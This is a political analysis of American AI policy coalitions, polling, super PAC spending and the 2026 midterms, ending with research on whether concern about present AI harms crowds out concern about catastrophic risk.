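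To get that result, supporters gave up the requirement that addressed racial bias. Public documents may still help outsiders detect bias, but the law did not require anyone to correct it.

In 2021, Colorado's legislature passed a bill on discrimination by insurers' software on a party-line vote. The bill set ten insurance associations against a dozen civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified. A year later, a bill restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics testified for it, and the technology's users disagreed among themselves. Nobody can tell which of the many differences between the bills mattered most.

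In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. Some Republicans objected two years later, when an amendment required certain employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues suspect the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may have seen notification as a first step while Republicans may have hoped it would prevent stronger rules.

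The research found that parties cooperated more easily when a problem seemed new than when AI appeared to worsen an old dispute. It covers only bills that passed before ChatGPT's release, none of which concerned catastrophic risk. Human extinction caused by AI is a new problem for legislators, so on this theory, worry about it should start out in both parties and divide them only after someone connects it to a subject on which they already disagree.

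### Saunders and Kling

Two writers argued in 2026 over whether AI was creating a new division in American politics or joining an old one. The political scientist Kyle Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, sorted politicians, donors and policy advisers into four groups as they stood in May:

| | Critical of AI | Favorable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, the former competition regulator Lina Khan, some labor unions | Governor Gavin Newsom, the investor Reid Hoffman, the New York legislator Alex Bores |
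| Republicans | Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, the broadcaster Steve Bannon | Vice President JD Vance, David Sacks, the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk |

Saunders noted that critics in the two parties attack large technology companies in similar terms but want different remedies. Khan challenged mergers, whereas Hawley wants to ban TikTok and reduce websites' legal protection for what their users post.

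The map is a poor guide to politicians' positions on catastrophic risk. Newsom signed California's safety law for the most advanced models and Bores sponsored New York's, yet both count as favorable to AI. A politician can support most uses of AI and still want strict limits on the most powerful systems.

The economist Arnold Kling, in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, replies that AI matters only to the most committed college-educated Democrats, who he says attack it because it makes a degree less valuable. He expects their hostility to become part of the "Omnicause", his name for a bundle of left-wing positions that includes opposition to Trump, Israel and the immigration agency ICE. He thinks most Republicans care little either way. He predicts that anyone who speaks in favor of AI at the 2028 Democratic convention will be "booed out of the hall".

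Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, agreed with Kling about ordinary voters, noting that he had been predicting since January that AI would activate existing divisions. But he maintained that leaders and donors had split in a new way, across party lines. He also saw a problem with the explanation that Democrats are hostile to AI because it threatens the value of their degrees, since older Democrats were more hostile than younger ones, whose degrees it arguably threatens more.

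Saunders named two events that could spread the elite split to voters. One, which he took from the political scientist Andy Hall, is a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points that people clearly blame on AI. The other is that the revolt against data centers in rural and conservative areas keeps growing. If either happens and voters still do not divide by their views on AI within an election cycle or two, Saunders will accept that he mistook a quarrel among donors for a new political division. Kling did not say what would prove him wrong, but a polite reception for a pro-AI speaker in 2028 would refute his forecast, and a large, passionate Republican movement on either side of the issue would count against his broader account.

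### Voters before the midterms

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported that in June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

By the fall of 2026 Democrats were more worried on most questions. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarized an AP-NORC poll from late September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covered the same month, as did *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in October, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had asked employed people about their jobs in February and March:

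| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety should come before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research |
| Worried that AI will cost them their job or hours | 50% | 32% | 18 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
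| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 | *Trump and AI* |

The partisan gap on AI regulation grew because support rose faster among Democrats than among Republicans. An earlier Navigator Research survey found that 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. Support then rose by 11 points among Democrats and 2 points among Republicans.

Republicans and Democrats differ in how serious they think AI's risks are, but a survey question with a low threshold can hide that difference. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov found a difference between the parties when it asked who thought the risks were *very* serious.

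These figures count against Kling's claim that AI matters only to a core of Democrats, because most Republicans want more regulation and think AI is moving too fast. His claim that AI matters little compared with other subjects is better supported. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that in a poll taken around the start of June, only 6 percent of registered voters listed AI among their two most important issues.

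Data centers divide the parties less than most AI issues do. Annenberg found that 49 percent of Americans opposed building them nearby and 21 percent supported it. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* (Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, 2025) found a 13-point party gap in concern about AI's effect on the environment, the smallest for any industry in the poll. In August 2026, a reporter on OPB described an "almost historic drop" in data centers' popularity over the previous year and said politicians in both parties were increasingly pushing back. Saunders cited Festus, Missouri, where voters removed half the city council over a data center.

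One of his two conditions therefore appears close to being met. But the fight over data centers has so far set voters in both parties against officials and companies without giving them much reason to switch parties. Where people disagree about AI, they have mostly split along existing party lines, as both he and Kling expected.

Polls show no consistent advantage for either party on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed Democrats ahead on AI, 42 to 29 percent. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" between the parties only when respondents volunteered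 that answer, which probably pushed some to pick a side.

Saunders had proposed the midterms as a test of whether hostility to technology companies wins votes for Democrats, but they are a poor test because people could have voted for Democrats for reasons unrelated to AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, Democrats led by as much on the cost of living as on AI, and by nearly twice as much on health care.

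### Cues from politicians

Most people need help connecting a technical subject to their politics, as with nuclear power, and American leaders have started to provide it. In February 2025 Vance told an international summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. That October David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, but Sacks was in effect accusing them of professing that concern for commercial gain.

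*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His argument places AI in the subsystem of national security and rivalry between states, where a proposal to delay dangerous models looks like a concession to a foreign government.

Republican voters have only partly accepted this. In the September survey of likely voters, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were unsure. Republican voters also get conflicting cues from Hawley, Bannon and groups such as Humans First.

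Democratic leaders have connected AI to billionaires. Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain*, an analysis of about 280,000 candidates' fundraising emails, found that attacks on billionaires were slowly merging with attacks on AI. Musk spent about $300 million to help elect Trump. Saunders thinks dislike of Musk, Thiel and Sacks is a large part of why Democrats turned against AI so quickly. Sanders has introduced a bill to halt data center construction.

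Control of the White House also affects opinion. Democrats want more AI regulation but have less faith in the administration that would carry it out. In February 2026, they were less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

### Is extinction a party issue?

Worry about human extinction from AI has begun to divide Americans politically. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were. This 17-point gap is still far smaller than the partisan gap on climate change.

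Liberals became much more worried. Conservatives did not become less worried, as they might have if Republican leaders had persuaded them that the danger was invented. Liberals' distrust of AI's owners may have made them readier to believe the worst. Alternatively, more capable models and warnings from the companies' leaders may have alarmed people across the political spectrum, while Republican cues limited the effect on conservatives. The two surveys cannot separate these explanations.

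Estimates of how many people worry that AI could end humanity vary widely with the wording of the poll. In the poll Jain described, 27 percent of voters thought it *likely* that AI would cause human extinction. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a *real possibility* that AI could destroy humanity, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent *concerned* about a threat to human survival. YouGov's figures are more useful for judging polarization because they show change over time.

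The parties agree on the general goal of keeping control of AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, with similar shares in both parties. They disagree more about how much to give up to achieve it. Respondents to the Politico poll were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce the risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to stay ahead of China.

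Polls differ on whether international AI agreements divide the parties. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (May 2026) reported that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Yet Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found large majorities in both parties for treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs. Respondents to the Fox News poll had to choose between cooperation and independence, an old dispute in American foreign policy, whereas Voice of the People asked about treaties with a particular purpose. Many Republicans may therefore accept a specific agreement on dangerous AI while rejecting international coordination in general.

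## The alliances against the AI industry, 2025-2026

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Opposition grew only after the vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would have voted no if she had known about the ban, because it violated states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, protested that the ban would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists the other opponents, including Bernie Sanders, union leaders, conservative Christians, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and 17 governors who otherwise supported Trump's bill.

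Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and adding exemptions. The compromise he negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Most opponents of the federal ban on state AI laws were defending children or the authority of the states, but the vote against it also helped those who feared a catastrophe. That September, California enacted its safety law for the most advanced models, which the ban could have blocked. As with the European halt on genetically modified crops, the opponents did not have to agree on what was wrong with the technology.

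### What the groups wanted before AI

Each group brought aims that were older than its interest in AI:

| Group | Earlier aims | Main demands on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors of proposed data centers | low utility bills, quiet, control over local building | no data center nearby, or strict conditions |
| Labor unions | jobs, pay, a say over new machinery | contract limits on how employers use AI |
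| Child-safety campaigners | limits on social media and smartphones | safety tests and legal liability for chatbots |
| Religious leaders | protection of family, faith and the special status of human beings | no machines that replace human relationships |
| Populist right | less power for large technology companies, less immigration | state AI laws, child protection |
| Sanders left | less power for billionaires, stronger unions | a halt to data centers, a share of AI's profits for workers |

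Among the AI industry's opponents, people living near proposed data centers have won the most. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a data center reportedly meant for Meta. More than 100 spoke against it, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an analysis by the news site Heatmap that found companies canceled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about 40 percent of the projects that faced such opposition.

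These victories do not necessarily reduce the computing power available to AI companies. One developer gave up a site in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project 100 miles north. Factories that make servers and electrical parts for data centers have met almost no opposition.

Unions have mostly dealt with AI through contracts, as they dealt with automation in the 1950s. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, actors gained control over digital copies of themselves, and studios agreed not to use AI to replace writers. But Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, would probably have no clear answer if asked what AI policy it wanted. In 2024 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also endorsed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic risk that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

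Some of the industry's critics do not want to slow AI down. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers urged caution in a letter to the White House, but wrote that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly".

### The Sanders bill

On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop data center construction across the country. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, though existing ones could keep running. The halt would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met eight conditions:

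- The government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they work safely and do not threaten working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers.
- AI companies share their wealth with the public.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills.
- They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
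- Affected communities can approve or reject them.
- They receive no government subsidies.
- They create union jobs with strong labor standards.

Only the first condition concerns catastrophic risk, and it covers other matters too. Because it applies to products before release, it might miss a dangerous model that a company trains and uses only internally. The Secretary of Energy would also have to publish quarterly reports on 11 subjects, including each data center's noise and cooling chemicals but not the AI models that run there.

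The bill's opening findings put much more emphasis on catastrophe. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also quote a call by Hinton and others to prohibit *superintelligence*, AI that would far surpass human abilities. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez therefore used the experts' warnings to justify the halt, but took most of the conditions for ending it from older campaigns over work, household bills and pollution.

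A halt would still partly address the original concern, because it would slow the growth of computing power. Another clause would stop exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to move construction abroad. But companies could keep training stronger models on the computers they already had.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The Associated Press led with safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment in a story that PBS published as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), and considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version (2026) in June, she began with government surveillance and sexual deepfakes. Merchant thought Sanders's warnings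 about human survival were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

Nothing here suggests crowding out. Sanders could have proposed the same halt without mentioning extinction, so the risk advocates gained attention and one thin legal provision.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, set out to assemble a coalition itself. About 90 people met at a New Orleans hotel from January 26 to 28, 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they entered the room. The attendees included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had urged Sanders to run for president, and pro-Trump commentators.

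The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, said that companies tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. The institute had drawn up earlier principles in 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who endorsed them.

The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles under five headings. The first, "Keeping Humans in Charge", mostly addresses the original concern about losing control of AI. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. It would also require powerful systems to have an off switch and bar companies from designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself without human involvement, resist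 shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The other headings cover monopolies, children, family and faith, privacy, and companies' legal liability. One principle would allow criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

The declaration leaves out data centers, energy, water, copyright, racial bias and collective bargaining, and it does not use the word "extinction." Every position in it won the support of at least 94 percent of the participants. Subjects that usually divide left and right, such as racial bias, which had split state legislators, would probably have done worse. The omission of data centers is harder to explain, since opposition to them unites neighbors of both parties, although construction unions want the work.

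The declaration's list of supporters includes the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon signed, as did Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who brought nuclear critics together in 1974. The list at first included the AFL-CIO by mistake, when only the separate AFL-CIO Tech Institute had signed. It also includes PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence, and three people from the Center for AI Safety.

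Signing committed these organizations to little, because they agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles. A teachers' union that signs has not, for example, promised to spend money on banning superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. But Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, helped draft the declaration and told Nguyen that legislators would find a broad alliance harder to ignore than her union alone.

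The institute has in turn taken up its allies' concerns. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes the institute's "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. In March 2026 the institute also announced a partnership with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, to train crisis counselors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Snow and his colleagues would call this frame extension, because the institute was founded to prevent extreme risks.

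### Humans First

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, created a new group. The center is best known for a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 its leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, began talking with Joe Allen, a writer on Bannon's program *War Room*. Allen objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits, and considers it blasphemous to try to build a godlike machine. He never accepted that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he thought warnings about it could start a movement.

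Zhang and a colleague incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the Center for AI Safety lent it money. The group launched in March with separate coalitions for the left and the right. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting at a New York church where Jeremy Ornstein, one of the three people from the center who signed the declaration, told the audience that billionaires and tyrants would both try to claim AI for themselves.

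In April the group became purely conservative, under Amy Kremer. She had organized Tea Party protests against the Obama administration and helped get the permit for the rally before the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, though she did not take part in the attack. Kremer said that members would not trust an organization tied to people who disliked Trump. Allen left because he had wanted a movement outside the parties, and the left coalition began to form a separate organization.

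Humans First talks mostly about "Big Tech" buying politicians, and increasingly about data centers. Besides the national day of protest in July, it planned a bus tour against data centers, modeled on the Tea Party's. Kremer also met members of Congress to argue for AI safety more broadly.

Its opponents on the right call it a front for *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in that movement, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

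Kremer replied that she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier. "I am not for sale," she said. But she would not give the size of the center's loan, which Humans First had not repaid, and the group did not answer a question about other funders.

The charge is right about the group's origins but describes its protests poorly. The protesters at Kenilworth in July were local residents, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, had learned only that day about Kremer's part in January 6 and said her focus was on opposing the data center.

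The Center for AI Safety may not have gotten what it wanted. It had helped found a group to build popular support for AI safety, but within months the group was campaigning mainly on data centers. That campaign did not necessarily crowd out AI safety, because without the Center these conservatives might not have discussed AI safety with Congress at all.

### Marching together in London

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI marched in London with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who thinks AI could end humanity, found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and disliked what he called a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood. He thought groups that disagree deeply should be able to cooperate where they agree, but he did not feel the other side was cooperating with him. He was only one marcher, but his complaint resembles the disputes over ideological purity that Benford and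 Snow found in other movements.

Many on the left complain instead that warnings about extinction advertise the industry's products by making them sound immensely powerful. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that AI companies began talking about extinction because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and had to seem revolutionary. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argued that much of the left had convinced itself that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore.

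The two sides disagree about the facts, so being more polite to each other at marches would not settle their dispute. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype and someone who thinks it is improving dangerously fast can both support a halt, but they will want different conditions met before it ends.

Organizers of a San Francisco protest on March 21 avoided the problem by keeping their demand narrow. They asked each AI company to agree to pause if all the others did, and left the details open. Michaël Trazzi, the head organizer, said he wanted a demand that company employees could support, so he had not tried to hold the largest possible protest. About 200 people came, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests over AI safety, making it the largest the country had seen. At least as many people had attended the planning meeting in Howell Township.

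### Money and rival candidates

The AI industry began putting money into elections soon after the proposed ban on state AI laws failed. In August 2025, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two new *super PACs*, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The more prominent one, Leading the Future, had backing from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its main opponent was the Public First network, which received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic through the nonprofit Public First Action.

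*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6, 2026. Industry-backed groups spent $27.9 million of this, and their opponents spent $44.4 million. Not all of the opponents were worried about catastrophe. Guardrails Alliance, funded by teachers' unions and AI company employees, and Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic strategists, mainly wanted to punish politicians close to the industry.

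Much of the money behind the campaign for limits on AI came from Anthropic, itself an AI company. Yandle's model raises the question of whether Anthropic would profit from the rules it wants, as David Sacks had alleged. Its donations are consistent with both his allegation and sincere concern. They also put the wider alliance in an awkward position, because many of its members campaign against AI companies in general.

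Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic congressional primary. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) also reports that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

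The industry's critics sometimes opposed each other. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee, whose backers included a super PAC led by Brad Carson of Public First. Foushee narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff, and Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener. Sanders's supporters and the safety donors both wanted limits on AI, but they disagreed on many other issues before Congress.

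### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, and calls AI a "newly prominent issue". It says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, all of which are current harms.

Catastrophic risk did come up in some races. One Montana advertisement showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had called for a ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself.

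Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which ranged from temporary halts to a permanent ban in the city charter of Edgewater, Florida. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) says data centers may have done even worse than Republicans.

In most other contests, AI probably did not decide the result. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue. Yet in an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two figures are compatible because few people think of AI first when a pollster asks an open question, but many will call it important once the pollster mentions it, especially if they connect it with electricity bills or corruption.

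Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to the party's use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Democrats clearly believed the issue helped them, since technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of their advertising spending.

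The super PACs' results do not settle the question. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats Public First supported, including Wiener, won, but most of its Republicans lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together between them opposed ten general-election candidates, all of whom lost, but nine were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. In one Florida district, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat a Republican supported by Public First, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money.

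The election's effect on AI may be larger than AI's effect on the vote. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. The neighbors' campaign, whatever its reasons, could then slow the growth of computing power, an outcome the most worried risk advocates want. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring tests and government approval for the most powerful models. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and then Trump's signature.

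Democrats would also have to agree among themselves. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes progressives who want moratoriums and worker protections, and cautious members who would start with disclosure rules and limits on addictive features for children. Others favor the safety lobby's demands, such as independent audits of advanced models and tighter limits on chip exports to foreign adversaries.

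## Whether other AI worries have crowded out catastrophic risk

The first complaints about crowding out in the AI debate came from people who worked on present harms. In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. That summer, researchers who studied bias, surveillance and working conditions objected that talk of extinction was distracting from damage AI was already doing. An editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". By 2026 the worry had reversed, and some people who feared a catastrophe wondered whether concerns about water, electricity bills and children's chatbots had crowded out their own.

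### The distraction argument

The distraction argument assumes that attention is scarce. Legislators have few hours for hearings on AI and little expertise in it. If they spend both on machines that do not exist yet, people denied jobs because of faulty software get no protection. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to expose bias in software, argued in October 2023 that warnings about hypothetical dangers divert money as well as legislators' attention. Other critics added that such warnings suit AI companies because they make executives the experts governments consult, yet require no changes to systems already on sale.

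The critics could point to Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk mostly concerned extreme dangers. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* noted that the Trades Union Congress told the prime minister that week not to lose sight of "here and now" threats to jobs.

Other institutions did not behave as the argument predicts. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so this one is weak evidence about their later priorities. But Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction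 argument, has since said publicly that he was wrong.

### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument on individuals in three online experiments in 2024, with different participants in each: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

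Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. Some read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

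The researchers then asked about *capability* (how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it), *likelihood* (the chance of the harm within ten years) and *impact* (how significant the harm would be if it happened). They added the likelihood and impact questions after the first experiment because they realized that the capability question might mix the two together.

The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the scale used:

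| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

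An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few would look significant by chance.

Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. But they also rated those harms as somewhat more likely, and neither effect appeared again in June. The June experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future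 Scenarios*, Hoes drew the suitably limited conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments count against one way in which distraction might work, by making ordinary people care less, but they do not test whether it happens inside institutions. A participant can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, but legislatures, newsrooms and foundations have to choose because they can deal with only so many problems at once, a limit Hilgartner and Bosk call carrying capacity. The participants also read five headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments do not show what months of alarming coverage would do.

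They also test only one direction. Some participants read about immediate harms, so Hoes and Gilardi could have reported whether such reading makes people care less about extinction, but their article gives no estimate of that effect. Its finding is therefore not evidence against the fear that concern about present harms has crowded out catastrophic risk, although campaigners sometimes cite it that way.

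### Which warnings make people act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, the British group that set out to test arguments against AI, published the results of a trial. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, an essay by a technology founder who recently took up AI safety, summarizes them. The group registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest on its index, at 100. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14.

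The order of these scores is more informative than the distances between them. The essay does not explain how Social Change Lab calculated them, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the most effective argument. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers would act, or that extinction was one-seventh as persuasive as pollution. Rescaling could also spread the arguments across most of the range from 0 to 100 even if average willingness to act ran only from 4.0 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale.

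The trial also offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, because people often say they would act and then don't. But the figure combines readers of all the arguments, so it does not show that those who read about extinction signed less often. Signing a petition online is also much easier than attending a planning meeting. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to current harms that affected others they felt responsible for. The timing may have influenced some answers, because the survey overlapped with a scandal over Grok, a chatbot used to make fake nude images of real people. Participants' written comments showed anger about child safety in the scandal's worst week.

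*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Extinction did poorly in both this test and Social Change Lab's, but jobs ranked only in the middle of Social Change Lab's index. Two of the four researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They consider extinction a real danger and want to use more immediate worries to build support for measures against it.

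The researchers offer psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s doesn't fit this explanation easily, because people who feared annihilation filled Central Park. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that people at the time knew pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but it implies that fear of extinction can mobilize people once they can picture it.

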